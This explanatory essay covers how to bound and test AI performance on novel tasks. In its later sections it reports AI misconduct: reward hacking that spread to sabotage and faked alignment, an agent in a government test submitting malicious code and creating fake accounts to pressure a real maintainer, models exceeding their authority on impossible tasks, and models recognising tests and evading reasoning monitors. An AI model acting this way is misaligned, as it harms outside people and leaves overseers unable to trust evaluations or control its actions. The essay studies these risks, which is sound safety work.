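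The hospital can then make a better prior from its own data. Pentina and Lampert describe a method by Parrado-Hernández and colleagues that uses one part of the data to learn a prior and the rest to learn the predictor. If the hospital uses 5,000 of its 10,000 records to learn a new prior that reduces the divergence from 200 to 5, the 2015 limit falls from 2.03 to 0.11. It could also prepare ten priors in advance and use whichever gives the smallest bound. Each bound must hold with δ = 0.005, which adds only about 0.02 to it at 10,000 records.

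### Testing a finished system

A held-out test is simpler: the hospital freezes the system and measures its error on labelled records not used in its training. In PAC-Bayes terms, the posterior equals the prior, so the divergence is zero, and the 2015 bound limits the gap to 0.03 with 10,000 records and 0.003 with a million. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to the test, limits the gap to 0.012 with 10,000 records and 0.12 with 100.

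The test requires only the system's answers. A hospital that buys a large network from a company usually can't compute a divergence, because it has neither the weights nor a usable description of the prior, but it can still run the network on its own patients' data.

Tests are less useful for rare, serious mistakes. If a system makes no such mistake on 300 patients, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it makes them on fewer than 1% of patients. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need to see no serious mistakes on about 30,000 patients.

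If the hospital tests 20 systems on the same 10,000 records and keeps the best, the limit has to hold for all 20 at once, which raises it from 0.012 to 0.017. The increase is small, but the calculation assumes that the 20 systems were ready before the test. If engineers adjust a system after each result and test it again on the same records, those records gradually become training data.

### Labels, later patients and leakage

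All these calculations need correct labels. For a new disease, a reliable diagnosis may require an expensive test or months of waiting, and doctors may order that test only for patients who already look ill. The labelled patients would then differ from the patients the system will be used on.

The calculations also assume that the labelled records and the later patients come from the same distribution. This is the IID assumption of ordinary learning theory, applied only to the new task. It is weaker than the task-IID assumption because it does not relate the new disease to any old one, but it can still fail. Suppose the test limits the error to 0.05, and a year later 20% of patients have a variant that did not exist during the test. If the other 80% are unchanged, the error could be as high as 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24.

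The result can be meaningless if the test records were in the pretraining data. Suppose the network memorised the hospital's 10,000 test records from the company's training data. It would make no errors on the test, and the formula would give an upper limit of 0.03 on its true error, even if it guessed on all other patients and was wrong half the time. The formula does not apply here because the prior depends on the test records. Records collected after training ended are safer, provided they don't repeat older ones.

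The bound remains valid if the training data contained other examples of the same disease but none of the test records. However, the disease is then not a novel task for the system, so a good score is little evidence of how well it would do on a novel task. Held-out test results also apply in use only if the system behaves as it did in the test, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently.

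### Refusing to answer on unfamiliar inputs

Unlabelled records are usually much easier to collect than labelled ones. They cannot distinguish world A from world B, but they can show that the new patients' test results differ from those of the old patients. A system that is allowed to refuse to answer could then pass some of the new patients to a doctor.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee for such systems that holds even if an adversary picks the new inputs. The learner gets n labelled examples from the old population and a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new one. The proof assumes that a single labelling function f is correct for both populations, and that f belongs to a class the learner knows. In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

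1. Fit a predictor h to the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a function that agrees with h on nearly all the old inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. Refuse to answer wherever the two disagree, and repeat the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no more such functions.

This works because f agrees with h on nearly all the old inputs. If h were still wrong on many of the remaining new inputs, f would be the kind of function the algorithm searches for, so the search would not have stopped.

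For example, suppose the training patients have readings between 0 and 50 on some blood marker, and those above 30 are ill. If every function in the class has the form "ill above some value", all the functions that fit the data classify a reading of 80 as ill, so the system can answer. If the class also contains functions of the form "ill between two values", some that fit the data have an upper limit of 50 and others have one above 80. These functions disagree about a reading of 80, so the system gives no answer.

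The follow-up paper *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) guarantees that, up to logarithmic factors, the system answers wrongly on a share of about √(d/n) of new inputs, where d is the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of its richness. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 0.01. The system also refuses at most a small share of future inputs from the old population.

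According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), learning with arbitrary test inputs requires both the option to refuse and the unlabelled batch. Without the option to refuse, the learner in our example would have to guess at 80. The batch helps by showing whether unfamiliar readings have become common. A single unfamiliar reading might belong to an ordinary patient of a kind that the training sample missed, and a learner that refused every such patient could refuse too many from the old population.

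The 2021 paper also studies a fixed penalty for each refusal. A shift then adds to the average loss at most the refusal penalty times the total variation distance between the old and new populations. If a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1, a refusal counts as 0.1, and the distance is 0.3, the shift adds at most 0.03. It could add up to 0.3 for a system that had to answer every time. Unlike the earlier distance bounds, this one remains useful when the old and new inputs have nothing in common, because the added loss is still no more than the penalty for refusing everyone.

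Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed in 2023 to test the new population as a whole. Their learner compares the unlabelled new inputs with the old ones, for instance by their averages and correlations. It then either rejects the new population or outputs a predictor guaranteed to have low error on it. It must accept, with high probability, whenever the two sets of inputs come from the same distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm relies on a search that can take far too long even for simple classes. Klivans and colleagues found fast algorithms for some of these classes, such as rules with a single straight boundary, when the old inputs follow a known bell-shaped distribution. The early tests could reject a whole population because of a tiny shift, so in 2024 Goel and colleagues developed versions that tolerate small shifts.

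None of this work covers a change in the labelling rule. Suppose patients with the new disease have readings between 0 and 50, as before, but readings above 30 now indicate health. The inputs match, so the test of Klivans and colleagues has to accept them. The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues will also predict labels for them, because functions that agree on the old inputs also agree on these. Its guarantee counts errors against the old rule f, which no longer applies. Klivans and colleagues also studied the case where no single predictor fits both populations perfectly. Their bound then grows with the smallest total error a single predictor can have on the two populations. When every label is reversed, this total is 1, so the bound is vacuous.

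A few labels would reveal a change this large. A system that had an error of 0.05 under the old rule would now be wrong on about 19 of the first 20 patients. The hospital could therefore use refusals to handle unfamiliar test results and a small labelled sample to check whether the meaning of familiar results has changed.

### Checking the answer

For some tasks we can check each answer directly, so the link between old and new tasks affects only how likely the system is to find an answer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so trusting the result didn't require a limit on Claude's chance of success. Nobody could have derived a useful limit from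 Claude's record on easier problems.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. It applied four criteria from a blog post published earlier that month, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. The formal statement has to express the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
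2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled all 17 million lines and got the same exported proof.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. The proof has to be valid. Lean's own kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

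Checking the proof was quick compared with the 167 years mathematicians had spent on the problem. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the full proof in less than half an hour.

With a reliable checker, a system can be useful even if 999 of every 1,000 attempts are wrong, because the checker discards those and keeps the correct one. But a system that makes more attempts is also more likely to produce one that exploits a flaw in the checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might use such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen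 an agent do this unless someone had asked it to.

Breitner responded by writing a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. The checkers worked on an exported file that could not run any code, so a malicious program hidden in the 17 million lines could not have interfered with them.

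### What a proof checker leaves to people

People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant. Xena's post gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. But if a mistake makes a statement too easy instead of false, the proof will pass.

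Mistakes of this kind are hard to find when the statement depends on many definitions. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement rests on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. In November 2026, Xena had not yet met anyone who had carefully checked the most difficult of those definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described its formal statement the year before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody had adapted the statement to suit the proof.

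A formal proof can also be valid without proving what its paper claims. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

Even if the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a difference in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a faulty step. The theorem is then still true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument cannot assume that Lean has checked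 it.

Checks like this are possible when we can state precisely what counts as a correct answer and when testing an answer is much easier than finding one. Proofs meet both conditions. So do factoring a large number, since we can multiply the factors together, and finding a timetable that satisfies a list of constraints. A diagnosis doesn't meet them, because no program can compare it with the patient's actual disease. Software can check a prescription for excessive doses and known drug interactions, but a prescription that passes may still be the wrong treatment.

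### Using a system in stages

When no program can check the answers, people can review them while the system is in limited use. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to patients who have not seen a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews and approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
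2. The system then issues prescriptions by itself until it reaches 500 patients, and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample of the prescriptions every week.

The first stage is a test on the new task in which the doctors provide the labels. A bad prescription takes up a doctor's time but does not reach the patient, so the company can collect evidence before it exposes anyone to the system's unreviewed decisions. If the doctors find no dangerous prescription among 100 patients, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit is about 0.6%. A problem that affects one patient in 1,000 still has about a 61% chance of not appearing among those 500.

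These figures depend on the quality of the labels. Nolla Health states that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but agreement doesn't measure how often the treatment works. A clinician who sees the recommendation first may also accept a choice they would not have made themselves.

The later stages assume that new patients resemble the ones whose prescriptions the doctors have already reviewed. The pilot's rules make this more likely by keeping the task narrow, since a new drug or a new kind of patient would change it. Only adults can take part, the system does not treat severe acne, and it can choose only from approved topical treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company to the services in its proposal, and every party must sign any change to that proposal.

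The patients can still change, though. The first users may be younger or healthier than those who join after an advertising campaign, and skin conditions vary with the season. If the company updates the model, the earlier reviews were of a different system.

The weekly samples are meant to detect such changes. Suppose a doctor reviews 20 prescriptions a week and the share of bad ones rises from 1% to 5%. Each sample then has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad prescription, so the doctor would probably find one within two weeks. It would take longer to tell a real increase from bad luck, since even at the old rate about one sample in six contains a bad prescription. Meanwhile, patients would keep receiving prescriptions that no doctor had seen. The samples are even less useful for small groups. If 1% of patients have an unusual condition, the doctor would see only about ten of them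 in a year.

Staged use suits acne treatment because the task consists of many similar cases, and a poor choice of cream usually does little lasting harm. But some new tasks consist of a single large decision, such as how a government should respond in the first weeks of a new pandemic. These tasks have no early cases to review, so any evidence has to come from smaller or simulated tasks, and relying on it means assuming that those tasks resemble the real one.

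## Broadly pretrained systems on unprecedented tasks

A government facing a new pandemic would probably consult a large pretrained model such as Claude or GPT. Developers first train such a model to predict an enormous amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing software and a grader rewards the better attempts. The training environment τ is the process that supplied the text and tasks, and nobody can specify it. Outsiders can't see most of the data, and even the developer has no list of the learning problems in it, since a single web page may contain a recipe, a chess game and an argument about tax law.

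We can't say whether responding to the pandemic has probability zero under τ or is merely rare, and we can't measure its distance from the training tasks, so we can't compute any of the earlier bounds for it. In controlled in-context experiments, researchers could vary the training tasks and see where the models stopped succeeding, but with a commercial model they can only test the finished system.

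Such tests address both whether the system can do the task and whether it will behave as its users and developers intend while doing it. For example, a model might work out an excellent vaccination schedule but not mention that half the figures behind it were guesses.

### Games designed to be unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls and the goal by playing. The games require only basic concepts, so knowing many facts doesn't help. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they are meant to test whether systems can adapt to "unknown unknowns" without earlier exposure. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%.

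By November, several models had nearly perfect scores. The table shows some of the percentage scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, alongside scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of static puzzles.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | October 17 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
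| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 95.8 | 100 |

The highest scores depend on how the tester connects the model to the game. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found a similar difference for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on the adapted setup and 62.7% on the standard one. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup and 35.2% on the standard one.

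Some of the low scores in the spring and summer were therefore due to the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compressed histories, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. But the setup doesn't explain the whole rise. Tripling GPT-5.6's 7.8% gives about 23%, and GPT-6 Astra scored far more than that even on the standard setup. An evaluator reporting what a model can do on a new task also has to report the setup, since the same model can get 70% or 100% depending on the setup used.

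### New games or a familiar kind of game

The scores could mean that models now generalize to novel tasks, or that the training environment now includes similar games.

One piece of evidence for generalization is that the reported scores come from games the organisers keep private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce overfitting and contamination. Memorising the public games would not be enough to solve the hidden ones. GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median successful person among the roughly 500 members of the public ARC Prize had tested. It invented a shorthand for the objects and rules of each game, and when the testers let it run code, it built tools as it played. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding a path, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and used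 another to check its predictions against what happened.

However, a new hidden game can still be of a familiar kind. ARC Prize lets anyone play sample games, so a developer could generate thousands in the same style and train on them. A hidden game would then be another draw from a familiar environment, and a high score on it would be the kind of success that ordinary meta-learning theory predicts. We can't determine from the scores alone whether any developer did this.

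The pattern in the table fits this explanation only loosely. Between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, the score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 2.5 points and the score on ARC-AGI-3 by 92 points. Two other models solve about 80% of the older puzzles and hardly any of the games. The games require a model to keep track of what it has learned over many moves, which a static puzzle doesn't, and a model that crosses some threshold in this skill could improve suddenly. We might expect the scores to rise together if both tests measured only one general ability to handle novelty. ARC Prize reports that frontier models' results on the games are nearly all-or-nothing, and that the models play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game's rules.

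Better evidence would come from training two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one is trained on exploration games. Only a developer can run this experiment. If both copies did well on the hidden games, the skill must have come from something other than the exploration games.

Outsiders could run older models instead. Anthropic did this in research on conduct, choosing models it had pretrained before publishing the test scenario, so the scenario could not have been in their training data. If a model that finished training before March 2026 did well on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup, that would be strong evidence of generalization. A low score would be harder to interpret, because older models are generally weaker.

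Existing models' scores on the day a new test is released are also evidence, since nobody has had time to train for it. On ARC-AGI-3 those scores were under 1%. But the designers were looking for tasks that AI systems found hard, so these scores probably underestimate how well models do on new tasks in general. A fairer test would collect new tasks from people who had not tried them on any model and would keep every task, including the easy ones.

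Even if the models did generalize, they did so within narrow limits. ARC Prize notes that the games have a tightly bounded format, fixed rules with no element of chance, and definite goals. In a pandemic, by contrast, the same measure can work in one city and fail in the next, and officials disagree about what counts as success.

### Good and bad conduct beyond the training tasks

A model that can do a new task may still do it in an unintended way. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, such as by making a program stop before its tests can fail. Anthropic studied the effects of reward hacking in November 2025, and Mowshowitz reprints the abstract in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on some of the coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train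 its own products.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its trainers' aims, and try to sabotage software, including the study's own code, although the coding tasks had not rewarded any of this. The researchers then gave it standard safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools. An evaluator using only the chat tests would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

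Three measures each worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last, called inoculation prompting, stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other tasks even though the model still learned to cheat.

Good conduct can also generalize beyond the training tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI with 5% of its RL data replaced by conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. They compared it with a model that had the same amount of training but without those conversations. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently by other researchers or teams, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage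 points. It did better by a statistically significant margin on 30 tests and worse by a statistically significant margin on three.

In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests for cheating on code. In the reverse experiment, conversations that excluded health and science improved performance on nine of ten health and mental-health tests. Overlap between the training and test topics does not easily explain these results.

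Jagadeesh and colleagues also ranked a range of OpenAI models on many tests of conduct and found that the average correlation between two tests was only about 0.11, so a model's rank on one test is a poor predictor of its rank on another. The tests do have something in common, since a single factor accounts for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% that chance would produce. But a model that passes all the existing tests could still fail a new one, and an unprecedented task is more like a new test than a repeat of an old one.

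The Anthropic and OpenAI results may differ because of what the models had learned beforehand. Anthropic's model had learned to cheat on agentic tasks before its safety training, and safety training on chat transcripts didn't undo that. OpenAI's model had not been deliberately trained into a bad habit of this kind. If this is the reason, good conduct generalizes more easily to areas where training has not already rewarded something else.

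### When training carries over in theory

Gao and Wolitzky's *Training for Alignment* (2026) offers a simple theory of how training in some situations affects behavior in others. A principal, such as an AI company, prescribes an agent's actions in the training situations. In response, the agent changes its own bias, choosing a compromise that keeps its actions acceptable by both its old and its new preferences. It then acts on the new bias in all the other situations.

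Suppose an adviser overstates its confidence by 1 point in every field, and the company trains it in half of the fields. If losses are squared, the old and new preferences have equal weight, and the adviser's bias has to be the same everywhere, then training it to overstate by a makes it overstate by (1 + a)/2 in the other fields. Training it to be exactly right (a = 0) leaves an overstatement of 0.5 elsewhere. Training it to understate slightly (a = −0.2) reduces this to 0.4 and lowers the average squared error over all fields from 0.125 to 0.10. Gao and Wolitzky prove more generally that the best training overcorrects in this way.

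The benefit depends on requiring the bias to be the same in every field. If the adviser's bias can differ between fields, the best compromise in each untrained field is still the old one. Gao and Wolitzky prove that when any pattern of bias is possible, training in some situations has no value for the others. Their result is close to the two-world proof, with patterns of bias in place of labellings. The improvement outside health suggests that bias in real models can't vary this freely, but nobody knows which patterns are possible in them.

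### An incident during a test

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It gave them internet access and turned off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, which the test's designers had not anticipated. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted.

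Cyber Daily reports that a configuration mistake left the tasks with no apparent solution, which AISI thinks pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In other words, the testers had wrongly assumed that good conduct would carry over to a situation they had not planned.

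In October, AISI published an analysis based on replays of the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks less frequent. When the researchers questioned the model separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful. A questionnaire about right and wrong would therefore have misrepresented what the model did when it was stuck.

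Impossible tasks have since become a common test. After another incident, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built one for the release of GPT-6 Astra to check whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. As with the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, the improvement could come from better general judgment or from training on similar cases. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added details about which of its tests it had built after training, and said that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

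### What varied training rewards

More varied training sounds like the obvious remedy, and in Anthropic's study more varied safety training did help. But variety also affects which strategies a model learns. To see how, we can use a formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection. In each batch of RL training, a strategy's weight, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows by

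Δθ = κη · π · Ā.

Here π is the share of attempts that use the strategy, Ā is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant of the training method. If the model rarely tries a strategy, its share grows slowly because the grader rarely has a chance to reward it.

Suppose there are E kinds of training task, all equally common. Each kind has its own trick, which the model tries in 10% of attempts at that kind of task. In 0.1% of attempts at every kind, the model instead uses a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. If all these attempts score equally well, each trick grows in proportion to 10%/E, because only one batch in E contains that kind of task, while the general strategy grows in proportion to 0.1%. The general strategy therefore grows faster than any one trick when E is above 100. If the model starts out using the general strategy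 in only 0.01% of attempts, E must be above 1,000.

*Physics of RL* finds the same type of relationship in another toy model, where a rarer reward-seeking tendency can still prevail if training is varied enough. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a general framework that splits the change in a trait's frequency into separate training pressures. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

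Doing what the user intends is a general strategy, as is reward-seeking. If graders always rewarded the intended behaviour, both strategies would earn the same reward and training would not favour either. If graders reward a shortcut on two tasks in every 100, reward-seeking earns more on those two and the same on the rest. The effect of varied training tasks on a model's behaviour therefore depends on how accurate the graders are. Accurate grading may explain why varied safety training helped in Anthropic's study.

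A model that aims for reward could behave well wherever a grader might see it and badly on an unprecedented task that no grader covers. The evidence that RL produces such models is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of RL and taught each that its grader favored one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Both results could be right if the effect depends on how much RL a model has had and how varied it was. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, it is far from certain that models with such aims will arise, partly because methods like inoculation prompting can make intended motives nearly as successful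 in training as these aims.

Early tests may not reveal which strategy will win. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that a model's conduct before RL does predict its later conduct, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically during RL. If L is the logarithm of the odds π/(1 − π), and g measures the behaviour's advantage under the reward, then

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg · π(1 − π).

If g stays constant, a behaviour takes about as long to go from 1% to 2% of attempts as from 2% to 50%. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes about eight times as long as going from 1% to 50%. A tester who checked the model at regular intervals could see almost no sign of the behaviour for most of training and then find that it was common.

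### When the model recognises the test

Behavioral tests have another weakness if the model can tell them from real use. Suppose one model always behaves well and another behaves well only when it detects a test. If the second detects every test, both produce identical results, and we can't tell from those results which model we have. As in the two-world proof, we need an assumption to choose between them, here that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

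A model that recognises only some of its tests can still weaken the evidence they provide. Suppose a model shows no misconduct in 300 tests. If it recognised none of them, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate of misconduct is below 1%. If it recognised 270 and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 30 are informative and the limit rises to 9.5%. If the same was true of all 300, the tests set no limit.

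*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it and sometimes said so. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which testers often rely on to find out whether a model has noticed a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without always saying so. If so, counting only the tests that a model openly identifies underestimates how many it recognises.

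Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated might attack a target because it thinks nobody can get hurt. This doesn't clearly explain AISI's incident, because the attacks were just as frequent when the researchers told the model that the target was real, though the model may not have believed them. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were in a test. Their conduct may have improved, or they may behave better when they notice a test, and we can't tell which from the attack rate alone.

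A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may be careful anyway. But evaluators can no longer assume that it will, and the assumption is weakest for unprecedented tasks, where there is no record of real use to compare with the test results.

### First attempts that cannot be repeated

Optimists about broad training make two claims. The first is that novelty becomes rare as training grows, because most tasks that seem unprecedented are new combinations of familiar ones. A pandemic response, for example, consists largely of statistics, logistics and public communication, and a model has seen a great deal of all three. The second is that skills and good conduct carry over to tasks that really are new. GPT-6 Astra's play on hidden games supports this claim for skills, and the improvement outside health supports it for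 conduct.

Others stress that some first attempts have to succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that we can't safely test the situations that matter most, in which an AI has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Developers can train and test a model only where failure would be tolerable, so its good behavior has to generalize to the dangerous situations on the first try.

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a related distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that we care only about average performance over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain the system. Unfamiliar tasks are manageable in these situations. The system does badly at first, much as a regret bound allows early losses, but its developers correct it while the total damage is still small.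 In high-stakes situations, the damage may be done before anyone can retrain the system. Christiano drew the distinction so that researchers could work on the low-stakes problem separately, and he didn't claim that every real use is low-stakes.

The optimists can reply that people can gather evidence before a first attempt. Engineers test the parts of a new aircraft and simulate it for years before a pilot flies it, and first flights usually go well. Carlsmith himself thinks that a thorough study of how behavior generalizes between safe situations might justify confidence about behavior in dangerous ones. People can also divide many large decisions into steps that they can check or undo, as in staged deployment, so perhaps very few tasks have to go right the first time.

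The best answer to the aircraft comparison is that we know why wind-tunnel tests carry over to flight. A wing obeys the same physics in both settings and can't detect which one it is in. Researchers have measured transfer in models, but they have no comparable theory of when it fails. If three of 53 tests got significantly worse while the average improved, the average is little reassurance to someone making a single irreversible decision that resembles one of those three.

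Both sides can accept the same figures. Suppose a model handles a billion requests a day, one in a million is unfamiliar, and the model does well on 99.9% of those. It then receives 1,000 unfamiliar requests a day and fails on about one. That is an excellent record if the failures are reversible, and developers can learn from each mistake, but one failure a day is far too many if some could be catastrophic and permanent. Broad training reduces the share of requests that are unfamiliar, but wider use can still increase the number of unfamiliar requests.

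The disagreement is hardest to resolve when a test can't reproduce what makes a situation dangerous. Giving a model a real chance to do great harm is too risky, and we learn little from a simulated chance if the model can easily tell it's simulated.

### What an evaluator can state

Suppose the government asks an evaluator whether a model is fit to advise it in the first weeks of the pandemic. After the model's training has ended, the evaluator asks 60 independent teams to write one emergency exercise each, and experts judge the model's advice good in 57 of them. The evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the model, in the setup the government will use, fails on fewer than about 12% of exercises of this kind.

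This figure applies to the pandemic only if the pandemic is no harder for the model than an exercise picked at random. The government can't check this beforehand, and it has some reason for doubt, because the exercise writers did not know about this pandemic. If six teams had each written ten exercises, exercises from the same team might have had a lot in common. In the worst case, the sixty exercises would count as only six independent draws, and even six successes out of six would leave an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate.

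A statement about conduct needs the further assumption that the model did not recognise the exercises being counted as exercises. Suppose the model never misled anyone in the 60 exercises, but its written reasoning shows that it recognised 48 of them. Counting only the other 12, the evaluator can state that the rate of misleading advice is below 22%, provided that the model did not recognise those too without mentioning it in its reasoning.

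If the government would accept at most a one in 1,000 chance of disastrous advice, it would need about 3,000 independent exercises without a disaster to show that the risk is that low, and there are not that many different kinds of national emergency to draw on. Any claim that it is must therefore rest on an argument about how the model works or how the pandemic resembles earlier emergencies. Without such an argument, the evaluator can recommend that officials use the model's advice only for reversible steps and base irreversible ones on evidence they can check themselves.
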